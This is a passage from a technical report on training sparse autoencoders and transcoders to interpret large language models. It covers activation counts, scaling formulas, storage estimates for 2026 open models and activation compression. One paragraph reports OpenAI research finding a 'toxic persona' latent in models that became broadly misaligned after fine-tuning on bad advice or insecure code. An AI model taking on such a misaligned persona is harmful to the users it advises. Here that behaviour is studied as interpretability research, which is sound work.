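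The savings also depend on how much loss of quality is acceptable. For Python code, tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubles the threshold to 80 million, and loosening it to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 20 million. With 128,000 latents and 640 million presentations, the stricter tolerance leaves only a fourfold saving. Koriagin and colleagues ran each of the 96 configurations once, so it is unclear how much chance contributes to quality differences this small.

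Some other measures did not follow EV. The researchers ran SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, on 24 of the SAEs trained with 640 million presentations. One test measures how well a language model can describe what activates a latent. Scores were high throughout, but SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents came close to their best scores only at 160 million unique activations. Their EV thresholds were lower, at 40 and 80 million. The accuracy of probes built on a few latents barely changed with recording size.

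Feature absorption even got worse with more unique activations for these two sizes. Absorption occurs when a general latent doesn't activate on a case that a more specific latent covers, as when a latent for cities is inactive on "Paris". None of the measures dropped sharply at the EV threshold, so the savings seem real for ordinary purposes.

They may not hold for rare features, which matter a great deal in safety research. EV is an average over tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has almost no effect on it. Such a feature probably doesn't occur in a test set of a million tokens. A researcher looking for a rare feature should calculate the number of tokens needed by dividing the number of examples wanted by the feature's frequency. A hundred examples of this feature would take about a billion tokens, even if EV levels off much earlier.

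### A formula for the plateau

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to the 96 runs. It first converts $N$ presentations of $U$ unique activations into an equivalent number of presentations without repeats:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,M^{-0.526}$$

Here $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^*$ sets how quickly further passes lose their value. The predicted EV is a ceiling minus one penalty for a limited dictionary and another for limited data:

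$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,M^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The dictionary size $M$ is in thousands and the activation counts are in millions. With these units, the formula reproduces the measurements. For 16,000 latents with 1 million unique activations and 128 million presentations, it gives an EV of 0.580, and the measured EV was 0.5801.

For the same dictionary with 20 million unique activations and 1.28 billion presentations, the calculation is:

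$$R = \frac{1280}{20} - 1 = 63, \qquad R^* = 103.3 \times 16^{-0.526} \approx 24.0$$

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 20\left[1 + 24.0\left(1 - e^{-63/24.0}\right)\right] \approx 466$$

$$\text{EV} \approx 0.760 - 0.0852 - 0.0235 \approx 0.651$$

So training on 20 million activations 64 times each is equivalent to training on about 466 million new ones, and the predicted EV is close to the best measured value of 0.653. Repeats become less useful sooner in larger dictionaries. With 16,000 latents, a recording is equivalent to at most about 25 times as many new activations, however many passes are made. With 128,000 latents, the limit is about 9 times.

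The formula is better for rough planning than for finding an exact threshold, because its typical error of 0.0048 is about as large as the tolerance that defines the plateau. In the example above, it predicts 0.660 when every activation is new, which is higher than any run achieved, so it puts the threshold at 40 million instead of 20 million. Across the 12 combinations of dictionary size and budget, it matched the measured threshold in six and was one step too high in the other six. When fitted without the largest dictionary, it predicted that dictionary's EV well at 1.28 billion presentations but less well at smaller budgets.

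At 1,250 activations per latent, a dictionary with a million latents would use 1.25 billion activations. With 10 billion presentations, or eight passes over 1.25 billion activations, the formula gives a lower threshold of about 0.7 billion, because the threshold grows more slowly than the dictionary. Both estimates are for a dictionary eight times as large as any in the experiments. Kimi K2 Thinking also has over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and the experiments did not include transcoders or dictionaries that span layers.

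If 1,250 activations per latent are enough, Goodfire's 3 billion activations would support 2.4 million latents. An SAE with 128,000 latents would need only 160 million activations, which would take up about 1.8 TB at Goodfire's compressed size, compared with 33 TB for all 3 billion. Given the uncertainty, a researcher would do better to request activations in batches. After each batch, they could train one SAE on everything received so far and another on half of it, with the same number of presentations. If the two SAEs perform equally well on the kind of text under study, more activations would probably add little.

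### Choosing the text

Most dictionaries are trained on text like the language model's pretraining data, which covers many subjects. Providers can sample that data directly, as Google, OpenAI and the Qwen team did. Outsiders usually rely on public collections such as FineWeb, C4 or the Pile.

It is unclear how much adding text about a rare subject helps. Templeton and colleagues found that rarely mentioned chemical elements often had no latent, but the text used to train the SAE was very similar to Claude's training text, so they could not tell whether the SAE or Claude itself had seen too few examples. More text about the elements would help in the first case, but in the second, Claude may have no clear representation of them for a dictionary to find.

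Passage length matters too. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, while the GPT-4o SAE used 1,024. Shorter passages let the same number of tokens cover more documents, but they leave out the activations a model has deep into a long conversation.

For a reasoning model, a recording that covered only prompts and final answers would miss much of what the model does. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one trained on a custom set of reasoning data and the other on a public mathematics dataset. The active latents changed markedly between the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its final answer. The first words of the reasoning, typically something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", behaved like part of the prompt.

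A recording used to study agents should include agent transcripts, in which the model calls tools and reads the results. Suppose a concept occurs once in a million tokens of transcripts and almost nowhere else. If transcripts make up 1% of a recording of 160 million tokens, the concept occurs 1.6 times on average, and the chance of missing it is 20%. If transcripts make up half the recording, the concept occurs 80 times on average. Long transcripts also contain repeated text, so the actual coverage would be worse than these figures.

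A dictionary that specialises in agent transcripts has fewer latents left for other things. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure this loss in their experiments with mathematics and code, because they tested each SAE only on the kind of text it had trained on. A mixture of general text and transcripts seems safer unless the question is very narrow.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

A researcher who already has a dictionary for a base model may not need to train another from scratch for the chat version. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues first trained SAEs on the base models with pretraining text. They then had the chat models reply to users' prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and continued training the base models' SAEs on the chat models' activations from these conversations.

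McDougall and colleagues had several reasons to fine-tune the base model's dictionaries for the chat model instead of training new ones. Earlier work at DeepMind had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version. Fine-tuning was also faster than starting again and kept the number of active latents steadier. Finally, it lets researchers compare the latents before and after to study what chat training changed. McDougall and colleagues do not report how many tokens the fine-tuning took, so the saving in activations is unknown.

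A base model's dictionary sometimes works on a chat model without any fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers applied their GPT-4o SAE directly to chat versions of the model, including some that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. One latent was more active in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" latent. The paper is good evidence that a base dictionary can reveal something important about a chat model, but it can't rule out that chat training also created features for which the dictionary has no latent.

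Fine-tuning can also turn single-layer dictionaries into one that spans layers. McDougall and colleagues initialized their crosscoders and CLTs with latents chosen from single-layer dictionaries, working from the earliest layer to the latest. Simply combining the dictionaries had produced many duplicates, so each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers. They began training with a high target for the number of active latents and lowered it over 50,000 steps. At a batch size of 4,096, this stage alone takes about 205 million presentations.

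In one crosscoder, the latents' directions were still fairly close to their starting values at the end of training. Much of the learning can therefore happen one layer at a time, before the researcher needs activations from several layers recorded together for each token.

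## What to record and how to calculate its size

The size of a recording is the number of tokens $T$, times the number of vectors per token $v$, times the width $d$ of each vector, times the bytes per number $b$:

$$\text{bytes} = T \times v \times d \times b$$

$T$ counts each unique activation once, even if training uses it several times. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes and a 16-bit number takes 2, and smaller formats exist. If the vectors have different widths, the sum of their widths replaces $v \times d$. The labels that link each vector to its source text add a little to the total size.

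The value of $v$ depends on the type of dictionary. It is 1 for an SAE, 2 for a transcoder, $k$ for a crosscoder on $k$ layers and $2L$ for a CLT on $L$ layers. A suite of transcoders, one for each layer, also needs $2L$ vectors, but each transcoder can be trained independently, so the provider can record and deliver one layer at a time. Training a CLT requires all $2L$ vectors for the same token together.

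Kimi K2 Thinking has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 values wide. With 16-bit numbers, the sizes are:

| Dictionary | Vectors per token | Size per token | Size for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE at one site | 1 | 14.3 KB | 43 TB |
| Transcoder at one layer | 2 | 28.7 KB | 86 TB |
| Crosscoder on four layers | 4 | 57.3 KB | 172 TB |
| Transcoder at every layer, or a CLT | 122 | 1.75 MB | 5.2 PB |

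These sizes are proportional to the number of tokens and the number of layers. With 300 million tokens, the number Draye and colleagues used for a CLT on a much smaller model, the size in the last row falls to 525 TB. A CLT on 16 of the 61 layers would need 1.4 PB for 3 billion tokens, but it could replace only those 16 MLP blocks.

### Checking the formula against published recordings

For Gemma 2 9B, which has a width of 3,584, Lieberum and colleagues stored 8 billion activations per site as 32-bit numbers:

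$$8 \times 10^9 \times 1 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{TiB}$$

They report about 100 TiB. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking and 3 billion tokens, the formula gives 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression. Goodfire doesn't name the number format, but if it was 16-bit, as is usual for running large models, compression saved about 23%.

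The formula also works for whole suites. The first Gemma Scope covers three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, or 204 sites. At 8 billion tokens per site, the formula gives 17.9 PiB, and Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 PiB. This calculation treats the attention outputs as being as wide as the residual stream, which is slightly wrong for both models. The project's total was about 20 PiB, or 22.5 PB, because some SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, others covered Gemma 2 27B, and the researchers kept spare tokens as a buffer. They released over 2,000 SAEs, about ten for each site. Training more SAEs on activations that are already on disk takes no extra activation storage.

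Gemma Scope 2 took about 110 PB, according to McDougall and colleagues, or about five times as much as the first suite. It covers the same three sites, plus transcoders, at every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If the researchers saved four 32-bit vectors per layer, 110 PB would hold about 10.6 billion tokens for each model, similar to the first suite.

McDougall and colleagues released CLTs only for the two smallest models. A CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does its computation unless the software skips inactive latents. Storage was probably not the reason for the limited release, since transcoders at every layer already need the same $2L$ vectors.

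The 110 PB is 21 times the 5.2 PB that a CLT on Kimi K2 Thinking would need. A large provider can therefore store a recording from every layer of a trillion-parameter model, though few outside researchers could.

### Widths and depths of current models

Open models' weights usually come with a configuration file, which typically gives the width as `hidden_size` and the number of layers as `num_hidden_layers`. Other entries are easy to confuse with the width. For example, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, a successor to K2 Thinking, lists 61 layers, a hidden dimension of 7,168 and an "MoE hidden dimension" of 2,048. The last figure is the width inside a single expert, and using it would make the estimate 3.5 times too low. *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka, 2026) describes K2.6 as keeping the K2 design, so the same figures should hold for K2 Thinking.

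Counting layers can also give the wrong number of vectors. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers, but only 48 are mixture-of-experts layers, and the rest fill the role of attention. Training a transcoder for each of the 48 requires 96 vectors per token, not the 216 you would get by counting an input and an output for every layer. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 78 layers but runs the middle 28 twice for each token. Recording every MLP input and output therefore takes 212 vectors per token instead of 156, and a request for one of the middle layers has to specify the first or second pass.

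The table gives the largest open models of 2026 for which both figures are available, plus one smaller model for comparison. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's model card, and those for the other models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the K2.6 model card and Raschka's catalogue. Sizes are for 3 billion tokens and 16-bit numbers.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | One vector per token | Input and output of every MLP block |
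|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 43 TB | 8.0 PB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 43 TB | 5.2 PB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 43 TB | 5.2 PB |
| Meta's 816B model | 816 billion | 62 | 8,192 | 49 TB | 6.1 PB |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 43 TB | 5.2 PB |
| Marin's 535B model | 535 billion | 48 | 6,144 | 37 TB | 3.5 PB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 4,096 | 25 TB | 2.1 PB |

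Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps K3's 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The catalogue lists only the depth of some other large models: 66 layers for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, 70 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 72 for Mistral Large 4 and 78 for Tencent's Hy4.

Width depends little on total parameter count in these models. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as A.X K2 but the same width, because most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters are in its experts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1/350 as many parameters as Kimi K3 but is more than half as wide. Recording one site from Kimi K3, the largest open model, therefore takes no more storage than recording one from A.X K2, although running Kimi K3 takes more compute.

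Companies mostly don't publish the widths of their closed models. Older models without experts were often wider than the ones in the table. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. A reasonable guess for a closed frontier model is a width of 6,000 to 16,000 and a depth of 50 to 130 layers. Activations for 3 billion tokens would then take up 36 to 96 TB for one site, and 3.6 to 25 PB for the input and output of every MLP block. If closed models resemble the large open ones, the lower half of each range is more likely.

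### Models with several residual streams

The estimates so far assume one residual stream per token. DeepSeek-V4 has four parallel streams, each as wide as an ordinary one. With $X_l$ for the four streams before block $l$, and $F_l$ for the block itself (attention or mixture-of-experts):

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the four streams into the block's input, a vector of width $d$. $C_l$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the four streams together hold 28,672 values per token, so recording them at one layer for 3 billion tokens takes 172 TB, compared with 43 TB for a single vector of width $d$ per token.

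To save space, a researcher could record only $A_l X_l$, the 7,168 values that enter the next block. This vector may leave out information that the streams carry to later blocks, so it is better for studying one block than for finding everything the model represents at that depth.

Transcoders need no more storage than before, because the input and output of each block still have width $d$. But tracing influence between transcoders is harder, because the connection between two latents now depends on $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$, which change from token to token, as well as on trained weights. A researcher who wants to trace circuits should request these too. For each token, they come to 24 numbers per block, or 2,928 for the 122 blocks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is less than half the size of one ordinary activation.

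According to Raschka, several other recent models have four streams, including Tencent's Hy4, GLM-5.3-Flash and ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Kimi K3 keeps the ordinary width but adds connections between distant layers, which it uses to weight and combine the results of earlier layers. "The residual stream after layer 30" could therefore mean more than one vector, and requesters should specify whether they want the vector before or after this combination. Kimi K2 Thinking has a single ordinary stream, so its estimates need no correction.

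### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router chooses a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. A transcoder for the whole layer needs only the layer's input vector and combined output vector. Both have the model's full width, so the export stores two full-width vectors per token regardless of the number of experts.

Saving each expert's output separately is worth the extra space only for studying individual experts. Kimi K2.6 uses 8 of its 384 routed experts for each token, plus one shared expert. Saving one input and nine outputs per token takes five times as much space as saving the one input and one output that an ordinary transcoder needs.

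The router's choices, saved as eight expert indices and their weights, take about 32 bytes per layer, compared with 28.7 KB for the transcoder's two vectors. They are worth including because some dictionaries, such as the one Bistras and Johnson tested, reuse them.

Some newer models also compress the vector before it reaches the routed experts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes how Kimi K3 compresses it from 7,168 values to 3,584 for these experts, then expands their combined output back to 7,168. The shared experts use the full-width vector. Recording only the compressed vectors would halve the storage but omit the shared experts' contribution, so a transcoder for the whole layer still needs the full-width vectors.

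### Choosing the layers

Recording four layers takes four times as much space as recording one. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest range of dictionaries at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, and they recommend these layers for everything except full circuit analysis. In Kimi K2 Thinking, these are roughly layers 15, 31, 40 and 52. Recording the residual stream at all four takes 172 TB for 3 billion tokens and 9.2 TB for 160 million.

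Researchers who record only one layer often choose one near the middle. Templeton and colleagues recorded halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. But the best layer depends on the question and the model. Choosing the wrong layer may be why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at first failed to change Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme.

Probes can help a researcher choose which layer to record, and they require little storage. For 10,000 labelled examples, one activation per example from each of Kimi K2 Thinking's 61 layers takes less than 9 GB. The researcher can train a probe at every layer, find the layer where the examples are separated best, and request the full recording there. This works only if the researcher can name a property related to the research question. Otherwise, it is safer to record several layers with fewer tokens first.

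Layer numbers also need a convention. In both Gemma Scope suites, layer 0 is the first layer after the initial token vectors, so "layer 20" is the twenty-first layer.

### The exact recording point

In most current models, the rescaling before each block is a step called RMSNorm. It divides the vector by its typical magnitude and multiplies each value by a learned number, the gain $g$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

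Here $\odot$ means multiplying value by value, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. "The MLP input" could mean the vector before RMSNorm, the vector after RMSNorm with the gain applied, or the rescaled vector without the gain. For their transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues moved the gain into the MLP block's weights and recorded the rescaled vector without it.

All three take the same space, but the vector before RMSNorm is the most useful. A researcher who knows $g$ and $\epsilon$ can compute the other two from it. Recovering it from either of the others also requires its original length, which rescaling discards, so the provider would have to save that length as one extra number per token. The gain is part of the model's weights, so the provider of a closed model might prefer to export the rescaled vector and the length.

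In an ordinary transformer, recording before RMSNorm also lets the two vectors that a transcoder needs provide the data for SAEs at three sites: the residual stream before the block, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the block. The third is the sum of the first two, apart from small rounding errors. Goodfire recorded only the third, which is enough for an SAE on the residual stream but not for a transcoder.

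Gemma 2 also applies RMSNorm at the end of each block. Lieberum and colleagues recorded MLP outputs after this second RMSNorm, in the form the model adds to the residual stream. Adding outputs recorded before it to the residual stream would give the wrong sum.

Attention outputs can be much wider than the residual stream. Both Gemma Scope suites record the concatenated outputs of all the attention heads, before the model projects them back to the residual stream's width. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads with 512 values each, so recording at this point produces 65,536 values per token. This takes about nine times as much space as one ordinary residual stream or the attention output after projection, each of which has 7,168 values per token.

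The typical length of an activation can differ by several orders of magnitude between sites. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided each site's activations by a single number before training, so that their squared length averaged 1. Researchers can do this after receiving the files. If the provider does it first, it should also send each site's number so that researchers can convert the dictionary's output back to the model's scale.

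### Tokens to leave out

Lieberum and colleagues didn't save activations for start-of-text and end-of-text tokens, or for the padding that brings short passages up to a fixed length. For their SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also left out the fixed tokens that introduce the user's message. These tokens are the same in every document, and their activations are much larger than others. They can dominate training because the loss uses squared error. If an activation is 100 times as large as usual and the SAE fails to reconstruct the same fraction of it, the error counts 10,000 times as much.

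Leaving these tokens out saves little space. One start marker takes up 0.1% of the recording for a 1,024-token passage and 1.6% for a 64-token passage. The model still has to process the markers, because later tokens can attend to them.

Repeated text can take up a lot of space. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so transcripts that begin with the same instructions have the same activations for that part, apart from rounding. If 1,000 agent transcripts of 20,000 tokens each begin with the same 4,000 tokens, a fifth of the recording is copies. Saving those activations only once removes nearly all of that fifth and stops the dictionary from training on the same examples 1,000 times.

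The first few ordinary tokens of a passage are also unusual. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAE reconstruction error started near zero and rose rapidly over these tokens. On the residual stream, it kept rising after that before levelling off. The first ten positions make up 16% of the data in passages of 64 tokens, compared with 1% in passages of 1,024. Short passages give wider coverage, but they also contain a larger share of these easily reconstructed positions.

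If it is unclear whether some tokens will be useful, the provider can save and label their activations so the researcher can drop them during training. Recovering unsaved activations would require running the model again.

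## Compressing stored activations

At 16 bits per number, 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking take up 43 TB. Rounding each number to 4 bits would cut that to about 11 TB. The rounding changes which latents a dictionary learns, but so does changing the random seed used in training. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, compared the two effects on two small models. The 4-bit files changed the dictionary less than a new seed did, but only with a rounding method that allows for channels with unusually large values. (A channel is one of the $d$ positions in an activation vector.)

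### Number formats and lossless compression

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a fraction that gives its digits. The 32-bit format, fp32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps all 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, so it covers the same range less precisely. The other common 16-bit format, fp16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so it is more precise than bf16 but cannot represent numbers above 65,504.

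The integer formats int8 and int4 hold only small whole numbers, usually from −127 to 127 and from −7 to 7. To store a group of values $x_i$ as int4, the software picks a scale $s$ from the largest of them, then saves the scale and the rounded codes $q_i$:

$$s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{7}, \qquad q_i = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s\,q_i$$

| Format | Bytes per number | Largest rounding error |
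|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 4 | 0.000006% of the number itself |
| fp16 | 2 | 0.05% of the number itself |
| bf16 | 2 | 0.4% of the number itself |
| int8 | 1 | 0.4% of the largest number in the group |
| int4 | 0.5 | 7% of the largest number in the group |

If the model computes its activations in bf16, they can be saved in bf16 without loss, and using fp32 would only double the file size.

Lossless compression shrinks a file without losing any data. It works on bf16 because most numbers in a file have similar exponents. For values that follow a bell curve, the exponent takes up 8 of the 16 bits but carries only about 2.5 bits of information, so an ideal compressor would save about a third of the space. The fraction bits are close to random and hardly compress. Goodfire's recording was about 23% smaller than the 16-bit formula predicts, which lossless compression of bf16 could explain.

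Lossless compression saves less on formats other than bf16. The general-purpose compressor zstd shrank Yeung's fp16 files by only 8%. Cloudflare (2026) notes that the 8-bit floating-point format fp8 also compresses less than bf16, at least for model weights. Saving much more than a third therefore requires rounding the values.

### Outlier channels

The simplest way to round activations to 4 bits is to give each token its own scale. This works badly because a few channels have much larger values than the rest. Suppose a token's activation has four channels, with a value of 70 in the last channel and values below 5 in magnitude in the others. The scale is 70/7 = 10, so the three smaller values all round to zero.

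| Channel | Value | Naive code | Naive result | Channel mean | Channel standard deviation | Standardized value | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.74 |
| B | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −3 | −1.11 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 |
| D | 70 | 7 | 70 | 49 | 10 | 2.1 | 7 | 70 |

The right half of the table shows the results of standardizing each channel first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The largest standardized value is 2.1, so the scale is 0.3 and the ordinary channels keep most of their detail. The squared error falls from 2.33 to 0.018. Standardizing adds almost nothing to the file size, because the whole recording needs only one mean and one standard deviation per channel.

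The naive version's squared error is only 0.05% of the activation's squared length, even though it loses three of the four channels. Real activations can be nearly this lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten models, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The cause is a small number of extremely large values in a few channels, often only on certain tokens, such as the first in a passage.

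Standardization can fail when the large values occur on only a few tokens. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens but reaches 1,000 on one token in a thousand. Its overall standard deviation is then about 32, and after standardization the ordinary values are so small that 4-bit rounding erases them. It is safer to compute the means and standard deviations without these tokens, and to drop the tokens or save them separately at 16 bits. Leaving out the first position was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

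### Dictionaries differ from seed to seed

SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired up the latents across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder directions and between the decoder directions. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

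The overlap shrank as the dictionary or the number of active latents grew, and it increased with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Many of the latents in only one SAE were easy to interpret, so a single training run probably misses some real concepts.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. That rate is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never.

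Removing the latents that almost always reappeared across runs damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same directions in every SAE, so they weren't pure noise. Each run seems to have divided up the same region of activation space differently.

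In models with massive activations, some of the latents that look most important are unstable across training seeds. For each GPT-2 latent, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much the model's prediction error rose without it. Of the 50 latents with the largest effect, an average of 47 had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. TopK training can build the dominant direction from many combinations of latents, and the combination varies with the seed. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the match rate among the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

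### Yeung's two tests

Compressing the training data also changes the dictionary, and Yeung compared this change with the effect of using a new seed. The main experiments used 20 million activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, computed and saved in fp32. Each TopK SAE had 12,288 latents, 32 of them active per token, and trained for about 33 million presentations.

One test runs a frozen SAE, trained on fp32 activations, on compressed activations and measures how well each latent's activity correlates with its original activity. The average correlation was 0.99997 with fp16, 0.985 with standardized 4-bit rounding, and 0.84 with naive 4-bit rounding. This is the right test for someone who only wants to run an existing SAE on compressed activations.

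The other test trains a new SAE on the compressed activations. Yeung kept the seed and token order the same, so only the rounding differed. A latent in the original SAE survives if some latent in the new one correlates with it above 0.9 on fresh fp32 activations. The count includes only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which make up about 40% of the dictionary.

These counts can be compared with two control runs. Retraining on identical bytes with the same seed reproduced the SAE exactly, so the ceiling is 100%. Retraining on the original activations with a new seed preserved only 23.0% of latents, which is the floor.

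| Change | Bytes per token | Latents that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None (ceiling) | 3,072 | 100% |
| Smallest possible change to one value in a million | 3,072 | 70.5% |
| fp16 | 1,536 | 60.6% |
| bf16 | 1,536 | 55.6% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 772 | 53.8% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 388 | 38.0% |
| New seed (floor) | 3,072 | 23.0% |
| 4-bit, naive | 388 | 15.6% |
| PCA to 256 values | 512 | 7.8% |
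| Random projection to 256 values | 512 | 2.8% |

Standardization raised 4-bit rounding from below the floor to well above it without increasing file size. The "rotated" format also applies a fixed random rotation to the standardized vector, which spreads large values over all channels. The rotation made no detectable difference at 4 bits.

The methods in the last two rows shorten the vector instead of rounding it. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. PCA keeps the 256 directions with the most variance, and random projection keeps 256 arbitrary ones. Both did worse than naive 4-bit rounding despite taking more space. PCA can lose rare concepts because they may lie along the low-variance directions it discards.

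Training is sensitive to tiny changes in the stored values. When Yeung altered about 15,000 of the 15 billion values, each by the smallest step fp32 allows, only 70.5% of latents still matched. In one run, a relative change of one part in 10 million to just the first batch left 64.7% of latents matching, while the same change halfway through training left 99.9%. Small early differences apparently grow until training settles on a different set of latents. Most of the drop from 100% to 60.6% with fp16 therefore probably comes from this sensitivity rather than from lost information.

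Many of the lost latents had only shifted. If a correlation of 0.7 counts as a match, 89.8% of latents still have a match after the tiny change, up from 70.5%, and 59.4% have one under a new seed, up from 23.0%.

Yeung also checked whether matched latents have the same effect on the model's predictions. For each of 300 latents, Yeung removed its contribution from GPT-2's residual stream, did the same for its closest match in a retrained SAE, and compared how the predictions changed. The effects were nearly the same for 38.7% of latents after standardized 4-bit rounding, about 23% with a new seed, and 12.7% after naive rounding. These figures are close to the correlation counts, so the ranking is less likely to depend on how Yeung defined a match.

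Latents that are stable across seeds mostly survive compression. Of the 774 that reappeared with both of two other seeds, 95.7% survived fp16 and 88.8% survived 4-bit rounding with standardization and rotation. Naive 4-bit rounding kept only 58.9% and tended to lose the same latents each time. It lost 24% of the stable latents under all three seeds, compared with under 1% for rounding with standardization and rotation. A researcher who trains several SAEs on standardized and rotated 4-bit files would therefore find almost all of the stable latents in at least one of them.

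### Why reconstruction error misses the damage

The SAE left 13.55% of the variance unexplained with fp16 and 13.59% with standardized and rotated 4-bit rounding, although survival fell from 60.6% to 37.7%. Reconstruction error can stay nearly the same while survival falls because many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. It does reveal the worst failures, rising to 19.7% with naive 4-bit rounding and 36% with PCA.

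In a model with massive activations, it could miss even those. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Reconstruction error is therefore a better check on compressed files when measured with that direction removed.

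### How far the percentages carry over

Apart from near-ties, the formats ranked the same in every setting Yeung tried with TopK SAEs, but the percentage of latents preserved varied with the model and the number of active latents. On Pythia-1.4B, a new seed preserved 15.7% of latents at layer 8 and 18.4% at layer 16. Standardized and rotated 4-bit rounding preserved about 26% at both layers. Naive 4-bit rounding preserved only 2.8% and 0.8%, respectively, much worse than on GPT-2. On GPT-2, the floor was 28.6% with 16 active latents per token and 14.7% with 64.

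Training with ten times as many presentations raised the share of GPT-2 latents preserved under a new seed from 23.0% to 42.3%. With this longer training, fp16 preserved 50.6% and standardized and rotated 4-bit rounding preserved 46.3%. The gap between the two narrowed from 23 percentage points to 4, which is encouraging for larger projects. Naive rounding still preserved only about 16%, so longer training did not make up for the information that rounding had destroyed.

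These experiments are small. Ten times the original budget is 328 million presentations, while the Gemma Scope SAEs trained on at least 4 billion tokens each. Yeung tested only two models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. The tests covered only the residual stream, not the MLP outputs that transcoders need. Yeung also didn't test fp8 or formats that give each small block of values its own scale. With JumpReLU SAEs, even fp16 preserved only 26.4% of latents, so close to the floor of about 24% that Yeung couldn't rank the better formats.

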